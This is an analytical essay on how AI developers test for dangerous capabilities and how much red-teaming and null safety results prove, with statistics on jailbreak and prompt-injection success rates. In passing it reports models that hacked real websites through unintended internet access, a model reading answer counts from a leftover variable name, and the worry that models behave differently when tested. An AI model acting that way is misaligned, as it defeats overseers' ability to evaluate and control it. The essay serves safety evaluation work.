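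It is unclear whether a dangerous model would have to pass these tests. All four measure prediction on harmless stand-ins for weapons work, such as a virus that infects bacteria. OpenAI argues that low scores on SHP2 "may indicate" limited Critical capability, which is weaker than showing that nobody could design a pathogen with the model's help. On the AAV test, Astra fell short of the limit but still scored 0.528, well above the 0.288 of a baseline built on a specialised protein model.

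A low score on a proxy test can be weak evidence about a model's broader abilities. On one retired test, Astra had to identify which of five similar proteins binds to a target, and it scored 0% against an old limit of 30%. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that proteins based on designs by a successor, GPT-6.2, showed evidence of binding to five targets in the laboratory. Specialised models helped supply sequences and select candidates. This was a later model doing a different task, so the result doesn't overturn the September verdict. But anyone who had read the 0% as a general inability to work with binding proteins would have misjudged where the GPT-6 models were heading.

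OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This layout would have addressed Stein-Perlman's complaint that readers of Anthropic's 2025 report mostly couldn't tell which tests mattered. It also makes omissions easier to see. OpenAI had named creative ideation as one of the main obstacles to reaching the Critical threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test of whether the model can invent methods in computational biology, partly as a proxy for scientific creativity. OpenAI labels the test exploratory, so it isn't clear what a high score would change.

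The improvement doesn't extend to every part of the Astra card. In the chapter on AI self-improvement, OpenAI reports that Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from the company's own research. OpenAI describes this result as still "below our indicative threshold for High capability" but doesn't give the threshold in the text.

### Anthropic's judgements and comparisons

Anthropic has moved the other way, from limits on particular tests to overall judgement. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under its February 2026 policy. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of that model's card, the new process puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. In its biology verdict on Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic wrote that the model "falls short" of the threshold for replacing rare weapons experts, without citing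 a test score in that sentence.

The overall assessments appear in periodic risk reports. The August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research and weapons, and Mowshowitz analyzes its argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On misalignment, Anthropic starts with tests of whether its models can pursue a hidden aim by reasoning without writing their reasoning down, leaving things out of their written reasoning or disguising their actions. The models did poorly. Anthropic infers that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and therefore that a severe and pervasive fault would probably have shown up by now. It adds that the harm from known faults is low and that its monitoring would probably catch most of the rest. Together, these claims imply a very low risk, which Anthropic raises to "low" because of its uncertainty.

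A reader can see where to challenge this argument. Anthropic concedes that many of the later claims would fail if the first were false. Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise tests and behave differently in them. He is more sceptical about monitoring. Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and it noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz still agrees with the final rating of "low". He mostly disputes how much confidence each step deserves, which is hard to do precisely because the argument uses words like "unlikely" and "probably" instead of numbers.

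For less capable models, Anthropic often reaches its verdict by comparing them with existing models. In July 2026 it noted that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as having very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 also starts from the fact that stronger models were already out, though Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnets.

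Comparing a model with a stronger one that has already been assessed saves effort and is often sensible, since a weaker model with the same safeguards should rarely add much danger. But the verdict is only as reliable as the one on the stronger model. In 2025, Stein-Perlman objected to a less careful use of this comparison, when Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, so being weaker than Opus 4 didn't make Sonnet 4 safe.

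### Google DeepMind's two lines

Google DeepMind uses two limits, an alert threshold and the higher Critical Capability Level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a predecessor of Gemini 4, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that mitigations remained active. In 2025, Google DeepMind had also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and said that revisions in the next few months could lead to a model that did.

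An alert is useful because it gives the company time to prepare before it has to decide anything. But the verdict depends on the second line, and knowing that a model lies between the two doesn't tell a reader how close it is to the upper one. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the Tracked Capability Levels that the company has since added between them, which call for a proportionate assessment and mitigations once a risk is significant but not yet critical. Results between the two lines can now lead to action, but the company also has to decide where to set the new levels.

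### Assuming the danger is there

When a developer can no longer rule out an ability, it can assume that the model has it and add the safeguards that the ability would require. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with an unreleased Astra model. Within days of seeing strong results in coding and cybersecurity tests, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It put the model into isolated test environments, encrypted its weights more strongly, monitored its reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

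Putting a model in the higher category as soon as a result is ambiguous reverses the burden of proof, because under the usual argument the model stays in the lower category until someone shows that it belongs in the higher one. The company can then act without waiting for a perfect test.

The evidence became stronger, and on September 1 OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, but experts later found that the test version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world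 critical systems", and experts could reasonably disagree about whether Astra met it. OpenAI was already treating the model as Critical, so resolving that disagreement would have changed little.

After such a reversal, it matters whether the safeguards work. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and the company added protections against them. From this and other evidence, much of it in an unpublished report, OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were "sufficient" for release.

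OpenAI doesn't state how low a refusal rate or how serious a jailbreak would have made the safeguards insufficient. A limit for refusals alone wouldn't be enough, because the model's refusals are only one layer of protection, and other programs check its inputs and outputs. The developer would need a limit for the whole system, including how quickly it finds and fixes new weaknesses.

The safeguards can also change much faster than the underlying ability. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological capability when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release. But an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). A week after hearing the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such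 request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A verdict based on capability would have been the same before and after the update, even though the model itself had gone from rarely refusing to always refusing on that test.

Treating a danger as real because tests haven't ruled it out also restricts legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Opus 5 instead, so Fable 5 can't yet be used for professional biology research or drug development. If such a precaution is unnecessary, it could hold back useful medicine, so developers have a reason to keep trying to rule dangers out.

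In biology, the reports still try to rule out a level of capability, but one level higher than before. OpenAI assumes that Astra is High and argues that it isn't Critical. Anthropic draws its line for Mythos 5.1 between known weapons and new ones. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical to rule out, so the case for releasing Astra depends entirely on the safeguards and the model's behavior.

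### Full reporting and a stated bar

Better reporting would help with many of these problems. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how companies should report chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report that follows it gives the number and type of questions, an example question, the grading method, the exact model version, the testing conditions, the uncertainty in the scores, and a human baseline or a reason for not having one. If a detail could help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

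Some of the criteria concern the verdict. The company should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether it registered those conditions in advance. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before deployment and any notable disagreement among staff.

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports against the list of practices in this standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by some test in at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, which included falsification conditions, example questions and full details of elicitation. The best-documented test in the o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the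 Gemini report met 5 of 19. Scoring required some judgement, so the researchers discussed each score as a group and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

The companies had published all three reports before the standard existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose unprompted. Much of the gap looks easy to close, because each company could copy practices that another already followed. For example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test, and only the other two gave human scores.

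But full reporting doesn't guarantee a good threshold. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, not the tests themselves or the conclusions about risk. A company could follow the standard fully, announce beforehand that only a perfect score would stop a release, and then release a dangerous model that scored 95%. Stein-Perlman thought at least two of Anthropic's 2025 thresholds were absurd, and he could say so because Anthropic had published them. The reverse also happens, when a company states a sensible threshold but describes the test in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the score is sound.

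The biology chapter on Astra is fairly strong on reporting tests but weaker on explaining the standard for release. It gives question counts, human baselines, thresholds and even the flaws that OpenAI found in its retired tests. In one of those tests, some versions of the model had worked out how many proteins were correct from a variable name that testers had left in the environment. An outside biologist has enough detail to argue that 0.60 is the wrong limit for SHP2, but can't learn whether a score of 0.61 would have changed anything about the release.

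## How much does it prove when tests find no harm?

A test of dangerous ability gives a score that a developer can compare with a limit, but a test of harmful behaviour often finds no failures at all. Before releasing the model Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, Anthropic sent it 300 requests that broke the company's election rules, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote. The model responded safely to all 300, according to a summary on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

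A null result, meaning a test run in which nobody sees harmful behaviour, doesn't show that the model never misbehaves. A model that gave a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would still give none in 300 requests about 74% of the time. How much a null result proves depends mostly on how rare the harm is and on whether the test would have caught an unsafe model.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same unknown chance *p* of giving a harmful answer to every request in a test, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that it answers one request safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it answers all *n* of them safely is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. To find the highest harm rate that still fits a clean run reasonably well, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

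(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of *n* requests produces no harmful answers, 3/*n* is an upper bound on the harm rate with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time. For Haiku 5.5's 300 requests, the bound is 1%. The test is strong evidence against a harm rate of one in 50 on requests like these, but a model with a rate of one in 200 would have passed it 22% of the time.

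The rule comes from medicine, where the statisticians James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations caused no deaths or even no complications. Researchers also use the rule to decide how many patients to study. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller safety study with a planned 1,250 patients. The researchers knew in advance that if none of these patients had liver problems, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

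In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same rule to public AI safety benchmarks. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 harmful requests. The approximation 3/520 gives a bound of 0.58%, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/520), gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest test set Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which gives a bound of 0.14%, or about one in 701. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trials, so ruling out a harm ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials.

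These bounds assume that the testers would notice a harmful answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report that they found none. In AI testing, the grader is often another model. If it catches only three-quarters of harmful answers, and its misses are random, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after 300 clean results rises from 1% to 1.3%. If it always misses one kind of harm, no number of clean results can put a bound on how often that kind occurs.

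Some statisticians object to using the upper bound as an estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious bound can backfire when used in a later decision, and that it is better to state what one already believed and update it with the test results. Suppose earlier models gave good reason to expect a harm rate of one in 10,000. If a developer entered the upper bound of 0.57% into its risk calculation after 520 clean answers, it would overstate the expected rate by a factor of about 57. The bound is still useful for showing which rates the test can't exclude, but readers need other evidence to learn how likely each of those rates is.

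### False certification

If a test finds no harm in a model whose true harm rate is unacceptable, the result is a false certification. The probability of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as derived above. The table gives that probability for four harm rates and four test sizes, again assuming independent trials.

| True harm rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
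| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A 520-prompt test almost always exposes a model that misbehaves once in 100 requests, but it misses one that misbehaves once in 10,000 requests about 19 times out of 20. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%, testers need 299 trials if the model misbehaves once in 100 requests, 2,995 if it does so once in 1,000, and 299,572 if it does so once in 100,000.

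Whether those rare failures matter depends on the harm and on how many people use the model. If users send 10 million requests like the tested ones each day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 100 harmful answers a day. That might be tolerable if the answers are rude, but not if they give working instructions for a weapon.

### Strong evidence about common harms, weak evidence about rare ones

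False certification concerns only the unsafe model. How far a clean run should change someone's mind also depends on how often an acceptable model would produce one. Kaur accounts for this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same result.

The calculation starts with a harm rate for an unsafe model, *p*ᵤ, and a lower rate for an acceptable one, *p*ₛ. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*ᵤ)^*n* for the unsafe model and (1 − *p*ₛ)^*n* for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

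Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ close to 0 is strong evidence of safety. The next table shows the results for 520 clean answers and a reader who initially thought the unsafe and acceptable rates were equally likely.

| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Unsafe model passes | Acceptable model passes | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the model is unsafe |
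|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

Finding no harm in 520 answers is weak evidence that a model is safe if the harm is rare even in unsafe models, because they would usually pass too. The result is stronger evidence when the harm is common in unsafe models, since one of them would probably have produced it at least once.

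Solving the formula for *n* shows how large a test has to be. To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ (0.5 to halve them, for instance), the number of clean trials must be at least about

*n* ≈ −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ)

Halving the odds that a model is unsafe takes 138 clean trials if the unsafe rate is one in 100, and 138,629 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur assumes a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. A perfect score on all of them would halve the odds only if the unsafe rate were at least about one in 72,000. It would cut the odds to a tenth only if the rate were at least one in 22,000, and to a hundredth only if it were at least one in 11,000. A developer that considers a dangerous release much worse than a needless delay should demand the larger reductions.

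The boundary doesn't depend much on the choice to compare each rate with half of itself. If the acceptable model never caused the harm, the boundary would move from one in 72,000 to one in 144,000. The ceiling of 100,000 trials matters more, because ten times as many trials would move the boundary to a rate ten times lower. Language models can now write test prompts by the million, but prompts from one generator are unlikely to all be independent trials.

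Kaur admits that the calculation assumes approximately independent trials and uses assumed harm rates, since developers have published few estimates for leading models. Kaur considers the contrast between one in 100 and one in 10,000 reliable, but not the exact percentages. Kaur also doesn't claim that help with weapons of mass destruction falls below the boundary, because nobody has measured its rate well.

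The rate also depends on what testers count as harm. If they count borderline answers as well as fully harmful ones, the rate rises, and testers can learn more from finding none. This only helps if unsafe models produce more borderline answers than acceptable models do. Where no such warning sign exists, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks for rare harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

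Kaur claims, more surprisingly, that a clean run can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of one in 100, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. But at that rate a single failure also suggests that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would fail about five times on average and an acceptable one between two and three times. The clean run outweighs a failure that suggests the model is unsafe only for unsafe rates between about one in 750 and one in 375.

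The comparison is also about how often a model does harm. Hundreds of harmless answers are little evidence about whether it can produce a certain dangerous output at all, but one reproducible failure nearly settles that question.

### When many prompts count as few trials

Test writers often start from a modest number of templates and vary the wording. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so the 20th version adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

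design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. The correlation is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of trials.

Suppose testers wrote 520 prompts from 26 templates, with 20 prompts each, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 520 prompts count as about 179 independent ones. The upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.6% to about 1.7%. At a correlation of 1, the prompts would count as only 26 trials, and the bound would be about 11%. Kaur warns that using the effective number in formulas meant for independent trials is only a first approximation, though better methods also make clustered prompts count for less.

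Developers can't estimate the correlation between answers from a run with no failures, because every answer received the same grade. They have to estimate it from another model that failed some of the prompts, or assume a cautious value.

Repeating a scenario many times raises the same problem. In another test of Haiku 5.5, an automated attacker tried 54 scenarios 200 times each, and Anthropic reports that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. If attempts at the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the 10,800 attempts would carry roughly as much information as 517 independent ones. The result would still be good, but it would be weaker evidence about scenarios outside the 54.

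A harm rate can be ambiguous when a report doesn't make clear what was counted. In the July 2023 model card for Claude 2, as Kaur recounts, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per answer is more relevant to users because they receive individual answers. The card didn't give the number of harmful answers, so that rate could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one answer to each of the four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were. Anthropic noted that about half of the sampled answers went wrong in one of the four cases, so the rate was probably between the two.

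Comparing two models' harm rates takes even more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. In 2023, Anthropic announced that Claude 2 was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 in an internal red-teaming evaluation. If a model's harm rate is 1%, testers need about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that its successor's rate is half that. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

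### One campaign, one trial

Red-teamers' attempts are harder to count than benchmark prompts, because each attempt can depend on the ones before it. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial. If the expert starts with the wrong idea of where the model is weak, the mistake may affect all hundred probes. A second trial requires another person, or a fresh run of an automated attacker, starting with no knowledge from the first. Applying the rule of three to the hundred probes would give a bound of 3%, which isn't justified because the probes aren't independent trials.

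One trial can still be strong evidence if the attackers are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team would fail to break an unsafe model 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are divided by nine, so someone who put the probability that it was unsafe at 50% should lower it to 10%. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 answers without harm to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models show the harm once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones half as often.

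Now suppose the team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 15% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by two-thirds, and the probability falls from 50% to 40%. Five independent failures would lower it to about 12%, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. If the team broke both kinds of model 90% of the time, a failure wouldn't change the probability at all. These are Kaur's illustrative values and don't describe any real team, but they show why a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a failure informative.

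A team can wrongly conclude that it has broken an acceptable model if it defines success too loosely, for example by counting any answer on a forbidden subject. In June 2026, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had rejected a claimed break of Claude Fable 5, partly because some of the answers contained only general information that was already public.

Testers need a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability or weakness in question, to measure how often attackers would succeed against an unsafe model. If the red team can't break the reference model, its failure to break the new model is little evidence that the new model is safe. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against these models. Testers also need to estimate how often the attack works on an acceptable model, which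 is harder because they first have to agree on which models are acceptable.

The reference model has to be about as hard to break as the unsafe model testers are worried about. In a collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute helpful-only models and switched off individual protections so that testers could probe the others. A helpful-only model is a good control for a test of dangerous knowledge because refusals don't mask its ability, but it is a poor check on the testers' skill at breaking safeguards, since almost anyone can get it to answer. A system with one known flaw in otherwise working protections would test that skill better.

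A team's earlier success can sometimes serve as the control. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. If the same team spent similar effort on a later model and found no jailbreak, that result would be meaningful evidence about the later model's safeguards, because the team had already shown that it could break a recent system with real protections.

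Anthropic's test with the automated attacker nearly had a positive control. The attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan, succeeded in 58% of its attempts on coding tasks against the older Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. The first figure makes the second much more informative, because it shows that the attacker could break a weak model. But Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, so some of the drop may be because it was tuned to weaknesses that Haiku 5.5 doesn't share. An attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 itself might do better.

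Public reports usually give too little detail for this calculation. If the four companies that found no serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra worked independently and each matched Kaur's discriminating team, their failures would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by more than 6,500. If each company instead succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, their failures would divide the odds by about five. Both figures apply only to weaknesses that the companies might have found separately. If they all used the same published techniques, their results would be closer to one trial than to four.

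### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

When attacks succeed, developers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that graders judge successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a Microsoft team, argues that many comparisons use rates that measure different things, so a lower rate than a rival's or a predecessor's may not be evidence of greater safety. Its examples come from research papers on older models, but developers make the same kind of comparison in release reports.

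Tests differ in how many attempts they count as one attack. In a published comparison of two attack methods, the newer one scored 89% and the older one 31%. The researchers collected 392 answers to each request with the newer method and graded the most promising, but graded a single answer with the older method. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The two scores therefore can't establish that the newer method was better, though it may have been.

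The requests may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 that another research team had written to violate AI companies' policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten political requests, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that complies with many requests in this set may simply be answering reasonable questions.

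Grading errors can create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate. If a grader correctly flags a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, the rate it reports will on average be

*t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers break half the time, and a grader that judges about 80% of each system's answers correctly but makes different mistakes on each. On the first system, it flags 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones, for a reported success rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, for a reported rate of 60%. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, though the two differ only in how the grader treats their answers. This can happen in practice, because graders have frequently mistaken one older Claude model's style of refusal for compliance. A larger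 sample would make both rates more precise without correcting them.

The Microsoft team recommends defining what counts as a successful attack, comparing only rates that measure the same thing, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the grader's errors separately for each system. They exempt red-teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour, since a single example can be valuable without a rate.

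### "Security theater" and what has changed since

Some of these problems come from the lack of a common practice. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or what to report. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers and volunteers at public events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. People with little time tended to look for harmful answers that were easy to get, so risks that were harder to find could go untested. Examples of the harmful behaviour became public in only half of the exercises.

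Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues note that a company's own team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team usually can't enforce such a recommendation. They conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", a display of precaution that reassures people more than it protects them.

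Feffer and colleagues aimed the charge at how companies and policymakers were presenting red-teaming, and didn't call the work itself useless. In all six cases, red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The researchers also relied on public information about a handful of exercises, and companies may do better work in private. They proposed a list of questions for red teams to answer. One is what level of risk would be acceptable for the weakness the team is looking for, and an answer would come close to a sufficiency criterion.

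Some reports have since become much more specific. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It separates the results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, showing differences that a single overall rate would have hidden. VentureBeat reported that in one coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

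The same figures show why it is risky to treat repeated attempts as independent. If every attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual figure was 78.6%, which suggests that some scenarios need only a few attempts, while in others almost any number would fail. A company can't tell from an average over all scenarios which kind its own use resembles.

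Developers have also begun to use shared tests. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts, for its own and other companies' models, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Within 15 attempts, that chance fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Stating the number of attempts removes the mismatch that made the comparison of 89% with 31% unreliable. But three of the rival models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were not tested on the part in which a model operates a computer through its screen. Attacks on Haiku 5.5 succeeded most often in that part, at 24.4% compared with 0.2% in coding, so its overall figure isn't comparable with figures that leave that part out.

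For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Retesting shows whether the company has fixed known weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones, since a model trained to resist particular attacks may pass without being safer in general. The latest attackers provide better evidence, especially if OpenAI also runs them on older models with known flaws.

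In a preliminary review of nine release reports from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. No report described how the trials depended on one another. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teamers still tend to stop once harmful content appears, and they rarely measure what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Without that comparison, a successful attack shows that the safeguards failed but not how much the failure would help someone cause harm.

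## Do results in testing carry over to use after release?

If a developer runs 100,000 independent trials and sees no harmful answers, using a grader that never misses one, the result rules out all but very low harm rates only for the kind of requests in the test. To conclude anything about real use, the developer also has to assume that the test resembles real use in the ways that matter. Kaur calls this a linking assumption and points out that without one, a clean run puts no upper limit on the harm rate after release. For example, a test might contain only single questions, while 20% of real requests come late in long conversations. If the model answers all of those late requests harmfully, its harm rate after release will be at least 20%, even if it got a perfect score on the test.

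Test results may not carry over to use after release because the test measures the wrong thing, testers didn't bring out the model's full ability, real users send requests unlike those in the test, or the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if a benchmark's construct validity is low. The review provides a checklist to help designers improve their benchmarks.

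A beginner trying to make a biological weapon would have to work in a laboratory, but the tests that developers can run quickly consist mostly of questions on a screen. Language models clearly help beginners answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who had only the internet got about 5% of the tasks right, and those who also had language models got over 17%. On a set of virology questions, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 with language models.

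*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether that help carries over to laboratory work. This is the trial that Anthropic supported and later called ambiguous. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

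The participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do each task and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics (building a virus from its genetic sequence), using a harmless virus. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

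Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this measure. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the study's five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance somewhat or more than doubled it.

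The trial was too small for such difficult work. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of beginners' odds of success with the AI models.

The participants' records show some of the reasons for the gap between on-screen and laboratory results. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text for showing how to handle cells. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

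This result doesn't show that models are safe in biology. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, since its participants were beginners with four hours of training in using language models, and a more skilled user might get more out of the models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. It does show that a developer can't infer the risk posed by beginners directly from a model's virology score.

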